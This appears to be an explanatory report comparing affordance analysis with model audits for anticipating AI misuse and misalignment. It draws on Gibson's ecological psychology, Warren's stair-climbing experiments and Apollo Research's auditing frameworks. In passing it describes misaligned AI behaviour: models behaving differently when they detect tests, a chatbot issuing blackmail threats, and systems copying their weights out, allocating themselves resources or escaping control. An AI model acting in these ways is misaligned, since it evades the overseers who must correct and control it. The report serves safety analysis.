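# Anticipating AI misuse and misalignment by analysing affordances rather than model properties

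## What affordances are and how they differ from what model audits examine

An affordance is an action that an environment or an object makes possible for a particular agent. A ledge at an adult's knee height affords sitting to the adult, but a toddler cannot simply sit down on it because it is chest-high for them. Some AI safety researchers propose to predict harm from AI systems in this way, by asking what a system, its tools and its surroundings make possible, and for whom. The more usual practice is a model audit, which examines what the AI model itself can do, what it tends to do, or how it works inside.

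### Gibson's definition

The American psychologist James J. Gibson coined the noun "affordance". In *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book on visual perception, he defined the affordances of an environment as whatever it offers an animal, "either for good or ill". His first example is the ground, which affords support if its surface is nearly horizontal, nearly flat, large enough and rigid enough. A physicist could measure all four properties in standard units, but how large and how rigid a surface must be depends on the animal, so the surface of a pond supports a water bug but not a horse.

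Affordances can be "for good or ill", which makes the idea usable for predicting harm. A knife affords both cutting and being cut, depending on how a person handles it. The brink of a cliff affords both walking along the edge and falling. Gibson treated such dangers as facts about things in relation to an observer, separate from the observer's feelings of pleasure or pain. The same feature, such as the knife's sharp edge, often causes both the benefit and the injury.

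Pan (2026), in *Affordances Theory*, a review of the concept, finds three conditions in Gibson's account. An affordance exists relative to what a particular actor is able to do. It exists whether or not the actor perceives it: a concealed door in a panelled wall still affords passage. And it stays the same when the actor's needs change. Gibson's illustration of this last condition is the postbox, which affords letter-mailing to a letter-writing person in a community with a postal system, including on days when that person has nothing to post. An analyst can therefore list affordances without guessing at anyone's motives. The price is that the list alone is no forecast of what anyone will do. (Scholars still dispute whether an affordance belongs to the object, the agent or the relation between them, and the designer Donald Norman extended the word to actions that people merely perceive as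 possible.)

In writing on AI, the word has a narrower meaning. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines an AI system's affordances as the resources its environment makes available and the opportunities it has to affect the world, such as internet access or the ability to run code. These are called "available affordances" below, to distinguish resources from the actions they make possible. Internet access, for example, is a resource that makes many actions possible, from reading a timetable to writing to a stranger. The playbook also separates affordances from permissions, which are authorisations to use an affordance in a certain way. A system may be able to reach and read a social media site, yet have no permission to publish there.

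### Misuse and misalignment

Misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes with the help of an AI system, as when a fraudster has a chatbot write scam messages. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists scams, fraud and blackmail among the well-documented forms of misuse. Misalignment is a system's tendency to act against the intentions of its developers or users. The report gives the example of an early version of a leading chatbot that occasionally produced threats nobody had intended. One user reported that it wrote "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you", among other threats.

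In the scam case the chatbot may be working perfectly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways in which AI could cause catastrophe, makes the point that misuse requires no departure from the user's wishes, since the user supplies the harmful aim. It writes what a person can achieve with AI assistance as

$$C_{\text{user,eff}} = f(C_{\text{user}}, C_{\text{AI}}, X)$$

where $C_{\text{user}}$ is what the person can do unaided, $C_{\text{AI}}$ is what the AI can do, and $X$ is the outside access available to the two together. The formula is only a schema. It has no calibrated numbers, and it leaves open that assistance may sometimes fail to help. Still, it shows where a model audit stops. The audit can estimate $C_{\text{AI}}$, while $C_{\text{user}}$ is a fact about the person and $X$ a fact about the setting.

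Other researchers define misuse more broadly. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, classifies any use of a system that did not fit its evident purpose as misuse, even if the user did not intend harm. Under its coding rule, coders also judge the use that led to the harm and disregard whether the system worked.

Misalignment is a property of the model, at least as a tendency, but the model needs an opportunity to act on it. Bengio and colleagues name three factors that would allow AI systems to escape human control: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the systems access and opportunity. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models, makes a similar division. It lists 14 model capabilities, 10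 model propensities and 13 "model affordances and other systemic risk sources". The propensities include misalignment with human intent, while the affordances list includes tool access, human oversight, the way a company releases its model, and the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors. Several items on the affordances list, such as weak security infrastructure, are not affordances in Gibson's sense.

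### What model audits examine

Capability tests measure what a system can do. The simplest kind measures the share of a set of tasks that the system completes. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes another kind, which comes from the psychology of testing. Each task $i$ has a difficulty $b_i$, the system has an ability $\theta$, and the probability of success is $\sigma(a_i(\theta - b_i))$, where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1 and $a_i$ sets how steep it is. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is one half, and more ability never lowers it. A tester who has estimated $\theta$ can predict results on tasks that the system has not yet tried. Safety tests usually aim to find the upper limit of what a system can do. Stix and colleagues define capabilities as what a system can do under ideal conditions,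 with the best prompting and sufficient resources, and warn that its abilities in realistic conditions may be very different.

Propensity tests look at what a system tends to do when it could also do something else. Testers typically write prompts meant to bring out a tendency, such as flattery or stereotyping, and report how often it appears. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues object that a rate of this sort depends on the mix of situations in the test, that the questions are often hypothetical, and that the result may confuse unwillingness with inability. They also point out that a tendency can do damage by being too weak as well as too strong. Suppose a system must choose between a certain 10 dollars, a 50% chance of 30 dollars and a 1% chance of 500. The middle option has the highest expected value, at 15 dollars. A reckless system goes for the 500 and an over-cautious one settles for the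 10. Their model therefore multiplies two S-shaped curves, one rising and one falling, so that success is likely only inside a band:

$$P \propto \sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta))$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the strength of the tendency, and $b_l$ and $b_u$ for the lower and upper limits of the band. In experiments on six families of language models, capabilities and propensities together predicted performance better than either did alone. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) builds on this work with a general set of propensities, so that testers can compare one system's profile with another's. *PropensityBench* (2025) tests AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps by using tools such as a browser, email or a command line. It examines what models would do under pressure if they had dangerous tools, and its results show that general capability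 is largely unrelated to safe behaviour.

Inspecting a model's internals means examining the numerical weights set by training and the processes that turn an input into an output. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that auditors need to do more than send inputs and read outputs. With deeper access, they can train the model further, which may reveal harmful capabilities that ordinary prompts do not, and use interpretability tools to gain firmer assurance about what the model knows and can do. Looking inside also helps because test results can mislead. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its good behaviour there is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

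Auditors already pay some attention to the setting in which a model operates, so the current disagreement is over where an analysis should begin. *PropensityBench* has to supply tools to test what a model does with them, and the European Commission, in its chapter, asks companies to test their models with the tool access they expect the models to have in use. Apollo Research's *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* recommends auditing in proportion to a system's capabilities and its available affordances.

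### The case for starting with the setting

How dangerous a model is can depend on where it is used. Stix and colleagues compare two military settings, one in which an AI system only scans and transliterates archival documents and another in which an AI system is in active use for targeting. A malfunction in the archive spoils some records, while the same malfunction in the targeting system could kill people. Bengio and colleagues draw a comparable contrast between a system with access to cloud computing, which has opportunities to create new computing resources or copy its own weights elsewhere, and a customer-service chatbot, which has no such opportunities. If the same model is harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, facts about the model alone cannot determine how dangerous it is. In its strongest form, the proposal is therefore that the setting should come first.

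Stix and colleagues give a practical argument for analysing affordances. They are concerned with loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system. They find no consensus on which capabilities and propensities could lead to it, which smaller skills those consist of, or at what level they become dangerous. Researchers disagree, for instance, about whether a system must be able to copy itself before autonomous replication becomes a threat. In 2025 Anthropic's first threshold for automated AI research was the ability to fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at the company, whereas Google DeepMind's was a substantial acceleration of AI progress. There is also no agreed way to add up several capabilities that are each below their threshold. By comparison, an organisation can already list the accounts and tools that a system can reach. For each item, Stix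 and colleagues advise asking whether the task needs it, considering "every action" it could enable, and then narrowing it through permissions. Access to cloud accounts, for example, would let a system allocate resources to itself or raise its own privileges.

If the setting stays fixed, with the same email account and the same permissions, and one model is exchanged for another, the risk changes, just as it does when the setting changes. The thought experiment with two settings therefore shows only that neither the model nor the setting is enough by itself to determine the risk. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found that systems with similar capabilities but different propensities differed predictably in how well they did their tasks. The argument for putting the setting first is that settings are currently easier to inspect, and it would weaken if the measurement of capabilities and propensities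 matured. Stix and colleagues seem to accept this, since they call a framework built on capabilities and propensities "intuitive and ideal" and offer their own as a complement to such work.

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing AI agents, instead favours analysing capabilities. It counts an agent's components and design as affordances and actions such as executing code or altering permissions as capabilities, and it argues that capabilities are a more holistic unit of analysis than specific tools. It gives the example of a connector to the code-sharing site GitHub, which lets an agent both submit code and read changes that other people have proposed. Much of this dispute is about terminology, since executing code is an affordance in Gibson's sense when an agent's tools make it possible. The substantive point is that an analyst who writes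 down only "GitHub connector" has not identified the actions it makes possible.

### Four tests of "more systematic"

Whether an analysis of affordances is more systematic than a model audit depends on what "systematic" means. The rest of this report applies four tests to both methods. These tests were devised for this report and do not come from any of the works above.

Coverage is whether a method finds harms that other methods miss. Evaluators can check this by applying two methods to the same system and seeing which harms only one of them finds. The advice to consider every action is meant to improve coverage.

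Agreement means that two analysts working separately produce the same list of affordances. If they do not, the result may depend more on the analyst than on the method. Under the European Commission's chapter, model evaluations should already be reproducible, and where people label the results, reporting how far the labellers agreed is one way to show rigour. A list of affordances should meet at least a similar standard.

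A method meets the discrimination criterion if it separates likely harms from merely possible ones. Gibson's example of a stone shows how hard this could be. A stone can be a missile, a paperweight, a bookend, a hammer or a pendulum bob, and these uses are all consistent with one another. An internet connection has far more uses than a stone. A safety team with an unranked list of several thousand possible harms does not know where to start.

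The last test, foresight, is whether anyone has used the method to identify harms before they happened. Passing it requires a dated prediction and a later event that matches it. Explanations after the fact do not count, because any harm that has occurred was clearly possible.

A method can score well on any one of these measures without being useful. An analyst who lists everything imaginable will score well on coverage and seem prescient whenever something goes wrong, but the list will have no power to discriminate. Two analysts who copy out the same software manual will agree perfectly without having found any harm. The four results therefore have to be read together, and for model audits they are also incomplete. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues showed that propensities estimated on one benchmark predict behaviour on tasks held back from the estimate. This is modest foresight about success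 on test questions, and it falls far short of naming a harm in the world before it occurs.

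## Whether an affordance belongs to the object, the agent or the relation between them

Gibson called an affordance "equally a fact of the environment and a fact of behavior", and left later writers to work out what kind of thing an affordance is. They still disagree, and Koutamanis (2025) finds no universally accepted definition or theory. The dispute affects how much an analyst has to know about an AI agent to predict harm from it. If an affordance belonged to the setting alone, a safety team could list what an email account affords without looking at the model that will use it, but the team needs some of the information from model audits if the affordance also depends on the model's abilities.

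### Warren's stairs

Several of the rival definitions use the same example, a person climbing stairs. In three experiments reported in *Perceiving affordances* (1984), Warren varied the height of the riser (the vertical part of a step) relative to people's leg length. To find the upper limit, he asked a group of short people and a group of tall people to look at stairs with different riser heights and judge which ones they could climb in the normal way. The critical height for each group was the riser height at which half of the judgements were "climbable".

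The tall group accepted higher steps than the short group, as one would expect. But when he divided each group's critical height by its leg length, the two limits were almost the same, at about 0.88. Lobo, Heras-Escribano and Travieso (2018), in *The History and Philosophy of Ecological Psychology*, give the model of the body that predicts this limit:

$$R_c = L + L_1 - L_2$$

Here $R_c$ is the highest riser a person can climb, and $L$, $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the lengths of the whole leg, upper leg and lower leg. A person standing on one straight leg has their hip at height $L$. Raising the other thigh as far as possible brings the knee to $L_1$ above the hip, and the foot hangs $L_2$ below the knee. If the upper and lower leg make up the whole leg, the formula reduces to $2L_1$, so a ratio of 0.88 corresponds to a thigh that is 44% of the leg's length.

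Someone with 75-centimetre legs should be able to climb a step up to about 66 centimetres high, and someone with 90-centimetre legs a step up to about 79. A 70-centimetre step therefore affords climbing only to the person with longer legs.

Warren's other two experiments concerned the most comfortable step. He measured how much energy people used on stairs with different risers. They used the least when the riser was about 0.26 of leg length, or 20 centimetres for the person with 75-centimetre legs. The riser that people preferred by eye was close to the one that took them the least energy to climb.

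An experimenter can use these ratios to predict the limit before a stranger has seen the stairs, but must measure both the stranger's legs and the staircase. OUHSC's *Climbability*, a page from the University of Oklahoma's health sciences centre, explains that Warren measured leg length by subtracting sitting height from standing height. The hypothesis could have failed, since the two groups' limits might still have differed after the division. *Affordances, Part 2* (2010), a post on a psychology blog, points out that a ratio has no units and so can show that a relation stays the same while the sizes change. The same approach worked for doorways. Warren (2021), in *Information Is Where You Find It*, describes how large and small people have different thresholds for passing through a gap, but the thresholds match once the experimenter divides the gap by shoulder width.

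The result has limits. *Perception of Affordance during Short-Term Exposure to Weightlessness in Parabolic Flight* notes that Warren compared people's judgements with abilities computed from the body model, so 0.88 is the point at which people think they can no longer climb, which matches the model. According to *Affordance Boundaries Are Defined by Dynamic Capabilities of Parkour Athletes in Dropping*, the figure is lower in elderly people and higher in women with very flexible joints, because strength and flexibility matter as well as size. The figure also doesn't predict whether a person who can climb a staircase will do so.

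### Affordances as dispositions of the environment

In 1992 the psychologist Michael Turvey argued that an affordance is a disposition of the environment. A disposition is a property that is displayed only in the right conditions. Salt in a packet is soluble, but it doesn't dissolve until it is in water. Dispositions come in pairs, and the partner of salt's solubility is water's power to dissolve it. Turvey called the organism's half of such a pair an "effectivity". Stairs are climbable, and a person's ability to climb them is the matching effectivity.

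Şahin, Çakmak and colleagues (2007), in *To afford or not to afford*, who wanted a definition precise enough to control a robot, reproduce Turvey's formal version. It begins with a system composed of two things:

$$W_{pq} = j(X_p, Z_q)$$

$X$ is the stairs and $p$ is one of their properties. $Z$ is the person and $q$ is one of the person's properties. The function $j$ joins the two, and $W_{pq}$ is the resulting system, a person climbing stairs. Turvey counts $p$ as an affordance of $X$, and $q$ as the matching effectivity of $Z$, if and only if there is a further property $r$ such that:

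- $W_{pq}$ has $r$;
- $W_{pq}$ has neither $p$ nor $q$;
- neither $X$ nor $Z$ has $r$.

In the example, $r$ is the climbing itself, which occurs only when the person and the stairs come together.

The middle condition is puzzling. *Affordances, Part 1* (2010), from the same blog, accepts that it makes sense for salt, which is no longer soluble once dissolved, but finds its application to action unclear. An adult who sits on a chair, for example, is still the same size. *Initial thoughts on affordances* (2025) also questions $r$, because philosophers do not usually count an event, such as a walk, as a property of anything.

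The bigger difficulty for prediction is that a disposition always takes effect when its partner is present, as when salt dissolves in water, but people often stand next to stairs without climbing them. Turvey's answer was that laws determine what can occur and circumstances determine what does. An analyst who adopts his account must therefore find out which circumstances lead people to take a possible action.

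In *Affordances Explained* (2003), the philosopher Andrea Scarantino argues that an object affords an action to an organism if, against a suitable background, the triggering circumstances would lead to the action with some positive probability. For a deliberate action such as climbing, the trigger is that the organism adopts the relevant goal. Scarantino also includes affordances that involve no goal, where something happens to the organism, such as falling through thin ice. Requiring a positive probability rather than certainty makes the analysis more useful for forecasting behaviour, because it allows for attempts that sometimes fail.

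According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, whether affordances are dispositions or relations is still disputed, and most experiments are based on the dispositional view. Philosophers have also continued to develop that view. In *Perceiving Potentiality*, for example, Barbara Vetter places her account in the tradition of Turvey and Scarantino.

### Affordances as properties of a system, or as relations

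Thomas Stoffregen rejected the dispositional definition in *Affordances as Properties of the Animal-Environment System* (2003). As Şahin and colleagues summarise his objection, an animal that perceived only properties of its environment would learn nothing about itself, and would still have to infer whether an action was available to it. This would conflict with Gibson's view that animals perceive affordances directly. Stoffregen's own definition starts from the same two things:

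$$W_{pq} = (X_p, Z_q)$$

For Stoffregen, the relation between $p$ and $q$, written $p/q$, defines a higher-order property $h$, which is an affordance of the system $W_{pq}$ if and only if the system has it and neither $X$ nor $Z$ does. The slash can stand for any relation, such as the ratio Warren measured, where $p$ is riser height and $q$ is leg length. In the stair example, $h$ is the possibility of climbing, which belongs to the person and the stairs together, whereas Turvey's $r$ is the climbing itself.

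The objection about perception is not a problem for a safety analyst, who can look up facts about both the agent and its surroundings and compare them. Şahin and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement comes from writers switching between the perspectives of the agent, the environment and an outside observer without saying so. When a person watches a dog push a ball, the ability to push belongs to the dog, being pushable seems to belong to the ball, and the observer sees a fact about the pair. An analyst assessing an AI system is in the observer's position.

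*Initial thoughts on affordances* explains that, in Stoffregen's account, an action occurs when an affordance coincides with the right intention. Critics had accused Gibson of overemphasising the environment and overlooking the subject's intentions. Luyat and Regia-Corte (2009) reply in *Les affordances*, a French review of the concept, that Stoffregen's version does not entirely neglect internal states.

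Anthony Chemero, also writing in 2003, went further and denied that affordances are properties at all. He took them to be relations between the abilities of organisms and features of the environment:

$$\text{Affords-}\varphi\,(\text{feature}, \text{ability})$$

The symbol $\varphi$ stands for the behaviour. "Affords-climbing" is a relation between the height of a particular step and a particular person's ability to climb, just as "taller than" is a relation between two people. It would be odd to ask which of the two people has that relation.

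Chemero used "ability" to mean a functional property shaped by evolution or an individual's history, so leg length is only a proxy for it. This explains why the stair ratio differs between elderly and flexible people. He also objected to treating abilities as dispositions, because dispositions never fail in the right conditions, whereas a good climber sometimes trips. *Chemero 2009 chapter 7 affordances etc* (2011) defends the dispositional account against this objection. A defender can always say that the climber tripped because some condition, such as a dry step, was missing, but that is hard to test unless the conditions are listed beforehand. For AI systems, which may complete a task in seven runs and fail in the next three, it seems more practical to treat an ability as something that can fail.

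In 2014, Erik Rietveld and Julian Kiverstein changed the other side of Chemero's relation, replacing the individual's abilities with those available in a "form of life", the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's term for the shared practices of a group. On this view, a violin affords playing in a community with violinists, even when the person holding it has never had a lesson. In *Situating the Embodied Mind in the Landscape of Affordances*, Rietveld says that the human landscape of affordances is very rich because people's practices and abilities are so varied. De Boer (2021) applies the idea to technology, arguing that the norms of social practices constrain how people use a device. This approach helps explain what people usually do with a tool, but it is less suited to predicting what one particular person can do with it.

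### What an analyst would have to measure

The accounts require different measurements. The table below lists them for a person who might climb a step and for an AI agent that might email confidential data out of a company.

| Account | Where the affordance belongs | Measurements for the step | Measurements for the email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turvey | The environment, given a matching effectivity | Riser height, the climber's leg length and strength, and the circumstances that lead to climbing | The account's settings, the model's ability to use it, and the circumstances that lead to sending |
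| Scarantino | The object, for a given organism in given circumstances | The same, plus the probability of success once the person decides to climb | The same, plus the probability of success once the model has the goal of sending the data |
| Stoffregen | The person and the stairs together | The ratio of riser to leg, plus the intention to climb | How the model performs with this account, plus its propensity to send such data |
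| Chemero | The relation between a feature and an ability | The step and the person's skill in climbing, including strength and balance | The account's settings and the model's skill with email, over repeated runs |
| Rietveld and Kiverstein | The relation between the environment and a community's abilities | How people in the community use stairs, and whether this person shares the practice | How people and agents in the company use email, and which norms govern that use |

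Şahin and colleagues add a term for an action's effect, writing an affordance as (effect, (entity, behaviour)). Applying the behaviour "lift" to a can has the effect "lifted". Several entity-behaviour pairs can have the same effect. For example, a person can cross a stretch of country by swimming a river or walking over the ground. Because harm depends on an action's effect, grouping actions by effect is useful for preventing harm. A company that blocks email attachments has not stopped a leak if the agent can paste the same data into a web form.

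Stoffregen and Wagman's *Higher order affordances* claims that many affordances, perhaps most, emerge from non-additive relations among other affordances, so one cannot find them by examining each affordance separately. The ability to read a confidential file is harmless on its own, as is the ability to write to a stranger, but an agent with both can leak the file. Each row of the table would therefore need measurements for combinations of tools as well as for single tools.

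### Whether the analysis can leave the model out

Every row of the table refers to the agent, which is the basis of an argument against replacing model audits with affordance analysis. What an email account makes possible depends on what the agent can do with it, so an analyst who concludes that an AI model can take an action has already made a claim about that model's capabilities. The argument holds whichever side is right about where affordances belong. Even on Turvey's account, which places them in the environment, $p$ is an affordance only if there is a matching $q$.

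A list of affordances already reflects a model's capabilities, but it can leave out the model's propensities, just as Gibson's postbox example leaves out whether anyone has a letter to post. A forecast has to include propensities, because it needs something like Stoffregen's intention or Scarantino's trigger.

When an action is easy, analysts may not notice that they are assuming the agent can perform it. Someone who writes that an email account lets an agent contact customers has assumed that the agent can compose a message, which any current chatbot can do. The assumption matters for harder actions, such as finding an unknown security flaw in a company's source code. Whether access to the code makes that possible depends mostly on the agent's skill.

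The best reply is that an analyst needs only an upper limit on ability. A builder who wants a ledge that no passer-by can step onto does not have to measure the neighbours' legs. It is enough to take the longest leg that anyone is likely to have, multiply it by 0.88, and build higher than that. Written out, the reasoning is as follows. Let $\text{Aff}(S, A)$ be the set of actions possible for an agent with abilities $A$ in a setting $S$. If extra abilities never remove an action, then for any model whose abilities $A$ lie within some larger set $A_{\max}$,

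$$\text{Aff}(S, A) \subseteq \text{Aff}(S, A_{\max})$$

If even the most able agent could not perform an action, the actual model cannot either, and nobody has to test the model to rule it out. Stix and colleagues come close to this approach when they advise considering "every action" that a resource could enable. The approach also suits the "available affordances" described in AI auditing, which an organisation can often limit without knowing much about the model.

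$A_{\max}$ is hard to choose. Builders know roughly how long human legs get, but nobody knows the comparable maximum for AI models, and newer models regularly exceed older ones. One option is to set the limit by testing the best models available, but that is a model audit. The other is to assume that the agent can do anything the setting does not physically prevent. Suppose an agent's database password allows it to read records but not to delete them. Only the database software enforces that restriction, and a sufficiently skilled agent might find a flaw in the software. Under this second assumption, almost the only impossible actions are those with no route at all, such as sending data from a computer that has no outside connection and no person who could carry the data out.

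Even where assuming high ability is safe, it adds actions to the list that the actual model cannot perform, so the analysis discriminates less well. For example, if the analyst assumes the model is a brilliant hacker, every piece of software in the company counts as a potential way in.

A high limit can also miss harms caused by too little ability. An agent that misreads an instruction and deletes the wrong folder does damage through incompetence, much as a toddler is more likely than an adult to fall down the stairs. These are cases of Scarantino's affordances without a goal. Extra ability may never remove an action that an agent can choose, but it does make some accidents less likely. An analyst who wants to avoid measuring the model must therefore consider the setting twice, once with a very skilled agent and once with a clumsy one.

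The reply does show that some conclusions about safety need no audit, because no agent, however skilled, can cause a harm if the setting offers no route to it. For the harms that the setting does allow, an analyst still has to find out whether the particular model can cause them.

### An equivalent of leg length for AI systems

A relational analysis would be easier if some simple measurement of a model could serve the same purpose as leg length in Warren's study of stair climbing. Warren could measure a leg without watching anyone climb. Leg length and riser height were in the same unit, so dividing one by the other gave a ratio without units, and the same ratio held for short and tall people.

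The nearest equivalent may be a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Developers state its size in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an analyst can count the tokens in a document. The ratio of a 300,000-token document to a 200,000-token window is 1.5, which predicts that the model cannot read the document in one pass. But the ratio covers only this one action, and an agent with a tool for opening files can still read the document in parts.

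The ability score $\theta$ in the testing model that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues describe would apply to many more actions. That model subtracts a task's difficulty $b$ from $\theta$. If we write $A = e^{\theta}$ and $D = e^{b}$, the difference becomes a ratio:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + (D/A)^{a}}$$

where $a$ again sets the steepness of the curve. The critical ratio, at which half of all attempts succeed, is 1 for every system. This looks like Warren's result, but it is true by construction. Testers infer $\theta$ from the tasks a system has passed and failed, which is as if Warren had worked out people's leg length from the stairs they managed to climb. Someone therefore has to audit the model to obtain the score. The same is true of the "time horizon" that the evaluation group METR uses, which is the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, at which a model succeeds half the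 time.

Developers also know some facts about a model before they test it, such as how many weights it has or how much computing power they used to train it. But these figures have no unit in common with a password, a mailbox or a bank account. No one appears to have found a ratio for AI agents that can be measured beforehand and holds across different models and many kinds of action.

The human research also shows that a critical point depends on how researchers define it. Franchak and Adolph (2014) complain that formal definitions vary greatly between studies, which makes the results hard to compare. For safety purposes, a point at which half of all attempts succeed would often be too high. If a system has a 1% chance of carrying out some harmful action, then in the formula above, with $a = 1$, the task is 99 times too hard for an even chance. But if the system can try 300 times, and each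 attempt is independent, the probability of at least one success is $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95%. With a limit of ten attempts, it falls to about 10%. The company that runs the system can set such a limit without knowing anything about the model, but it needs to estimate the chance of success per attempt to know whether ten attempts are too many.

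## Affordances as one link in the causal chain from a model to its effects

What an AI agent can do depends on both the agent and its setting, so an analyst needs a way to record facts about each separately. Lee Sharkey and colleagues at Apollo Research proposed one in November 2023. Their framework for auditing AI starts with a system's effects on the world and works backwards through the causes, one of which is the system's available affordances. Two years later Stix and colleagues, also at Apollo Research, built a practical procedure around affordances.

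### From effects back to causes

Suppose an AI agent emails a company's customer list to a stranger. The effect is that the stranger now has the list. The direct cause is the system's behaviour, which Sharkey and colleagues define as the actions or outputs a system actually produces, together with the context in which they occur. Here the action is sending one email with an attachment, and the context includes the prompt the agent was responding to.

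The message had several causes. The agent had an email account and access to the file, which are available affordances. It could find and attach the file, which is a capability. It sent the file when it could have left it alone, which is evidence about its propensities.

Capabilities and propensities depend in turn on the system's "mechanistic structure", the algorithms it runs internally. Which algorithms it learns depends on its training data and on "effective compute", the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently the training method uses it. The remaining causes are human decisions. Developers design the training and decide who may use the system, security teams try to stop anyone from stealing it, and companies and governments set the rules.

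Sharkey and colleagues match these causes with five kinds of audit: evaluations of the system itself, and audits of training design, deployment, security and governance. Two of these, deployment and security audits, deal mainly with affordances. According to Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023), deployment audits are meant to prevent people from deliberately giving a system too much access, and security audits to prevent it from getting too much by accident. In the example of the leaked list, a deployment auditor would ask whether the agent needed an email account, and a security auditor would ask why it could open the customer file.

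The framework covers AI systems, which include the model, the standing instructions that developers put in front of every prompt, and any database the system retrieves text from. Sharkey and colleagues include the instructions and databases because they change what the model can do. For example, a model with no skill at hacking may acquire some if its instructions contain the manual for a hacking program.

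### Absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities

The same system can do different things in different settings, so Sharkey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of capability. A system's absolute capabilities are all the behaviours it could exhibit given any hypothetical set of affordances. Its contextual capabilities are the behaviours it could exhibit with the affordances it has now. Its reachable capabilities are the contextual ones plus those it could exhibit with affordances it could eventually obtain.

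They draw the three as nested sets. As before, let $\text{Aff}(S, A)$ be the set of actions possible in a setting $S$ for an agent with abilities $A$. Let $S_0$ be the present setting, and let $R(S_0, A)$ be all the settings that the system could bring about from there, including $S_0$ itself. Then

$$\underbrace{\text{Aff}(S_0, A)}_{\text{contextual}} \;\subseteq\; \underbrace{\bigcup_{S \in R(S_0, A)} \text{Aff}(S, A)}_{\text{reachable}} \;\subseteq\; \underbrace{\bigcup_{S} \text{Aff}(S, A)}_{\text{absolute}}$$

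A trained chatbot that exists only as a stored file has the absolute capability to hold a conversation. It lacks the contextual capability because it isn't running, and conversation isn't reachable either, because the file cannot load itself.

If a system could browse the web with an internet connection but doesn't have one, browsing is an absolute capability of the system but not a contextual one. It is a reachable capability if the system could get a connection, for instance by asking someone for one.

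The third example is adding two six-digit numbers, which Sharkey and colleagues thought might be too hard for GPT-4. If the system can browse the web, it can use an online calculator to get the right answer. They therefore count the addition as a reachable capability, not a contextual one.

In this last example, a system with a browser arguably already has every free calculator on the web. The addition is a contextual capability if an analyst treats the web as one affordance, but only a reachable one if each page counts as a separate affordance. Sharkey and colleagues give no rule for dividing affordances, so two analysts could classify the same action differently. They would be more likely to agree if they recorded how many steps the system needs to reach the action.

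Absolute capabilities are difficult to measure because no one can test a system with every possible set of tools. Sharkey and colleagues accept that behavioural tests can show that a system has an absolute capability but cannot conclusively show that it lacks one. They hope that inspecting a system's internals will eventually help. For example, if auditors could see that a system had no knowledge of dangerous pathogens, they could predict that it could not explain how to make a bioweapon.

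The definition also doesn't require reliability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a stricter philosophical account, on which a system has a capability only when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". A system that completes a harmful task once in 300 attempts has an absolute capability but doesn't meet the stricter definition. The looser definition suits safety work better when a single success could cause the harm.

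### What determines the available affordances

Sharkey and colleagues name four factors that determine which affordances a system has:

- how widely people distribute it, which covers the number of people it interacts with and how far they have built it into other systems;
- its actuators, interfaces and scaffolding, such as robot arms, code interpreters, plugins and programs that pass one model's output to another;
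- whether its training is offline, on data that developers collected beforehand, or online, on the results of its own actions;
- guardrails, such as a filter on its outputs or a rule that it must ask a person before it spends money, runs code or starts new copies of itself.

The type of training matters because a system can do harm before anyone releases it. During offline training, its absolute capabilities may grow a great deal, but it can only make predictions about the training data. During online training, it has to act on something, possibly real people. Sharkey and colleagues argue that the distinction between training and deployment is relevant to risk only because it roughly corresponds to differences in the affordances available to the system.

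Users may be unable to tell a guardrail from a propensity. GPT-3.5 usually refused to write harmful content, but users who got around its training showed that it could, so Sharkey and colleagues classify the refusal as a propensity. The image generator Stable Diffusion used a separate filter to block sexually explicit pictures, and they classify the filter as a limit on affordances. The difference matters if someone steals the model, because a thief can run it without the filter but has to retrain or trick it to get past a refusal.

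One of their main recommendations is to audit any decision to expand a system's affordances, such as a wider release, a new plugin or a looser guardrail. The audit should include a risk assessment, scenario planning and evaluations. They also want developers to release systems in stages, for instance to trusted evaluators first and to the public last, with an audit before each stage. New affordances are easier to notice than new capabilities because someone usually has to switch a tool on.

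But the audit rule depends on somebody proposing a change. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies three safety-engineering methods to AI and finds that safety margins can shrink through ordinary use, without any component failing. For example, code written by an agent gradually becomes the baseline against which people judge the agent's later code. This doesn't prompt an audit, because nobody has added a tool. The paper also finds that published frameworks specify who may expand a system's deployment but not who may reduce it. Sharkey and colleagues do ask for clear ways to restrict affordances, but their audit rule applies only when affordances grow.

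### Whether capabilities and affordances are independent

Sharkey and colleagues call absolute capabilities and available affordances "orthogonal" in the caption to a diagram that shows the need for auditing rising with both. If they mean only that affordances can change while absolute capabilities stay the same, this is true by definition, because absolute capabilities include whatever a system could do with any hypothetical affordance. Giving a system a browser therefore cannot add to them.

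The claim that capabilities and affordances are "orthogonal" fails for very capable systems if it means that a system's capabilities have no influence on the affordances it will end up with. Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge in the same part of the paper that they expect the two to become positively correlated at high levels of capability, because a very capable system is a more attractive target for thieves and is better able to copy itself out of the company's computers. Theft or self-copying would give the system affordances that nobody approved.

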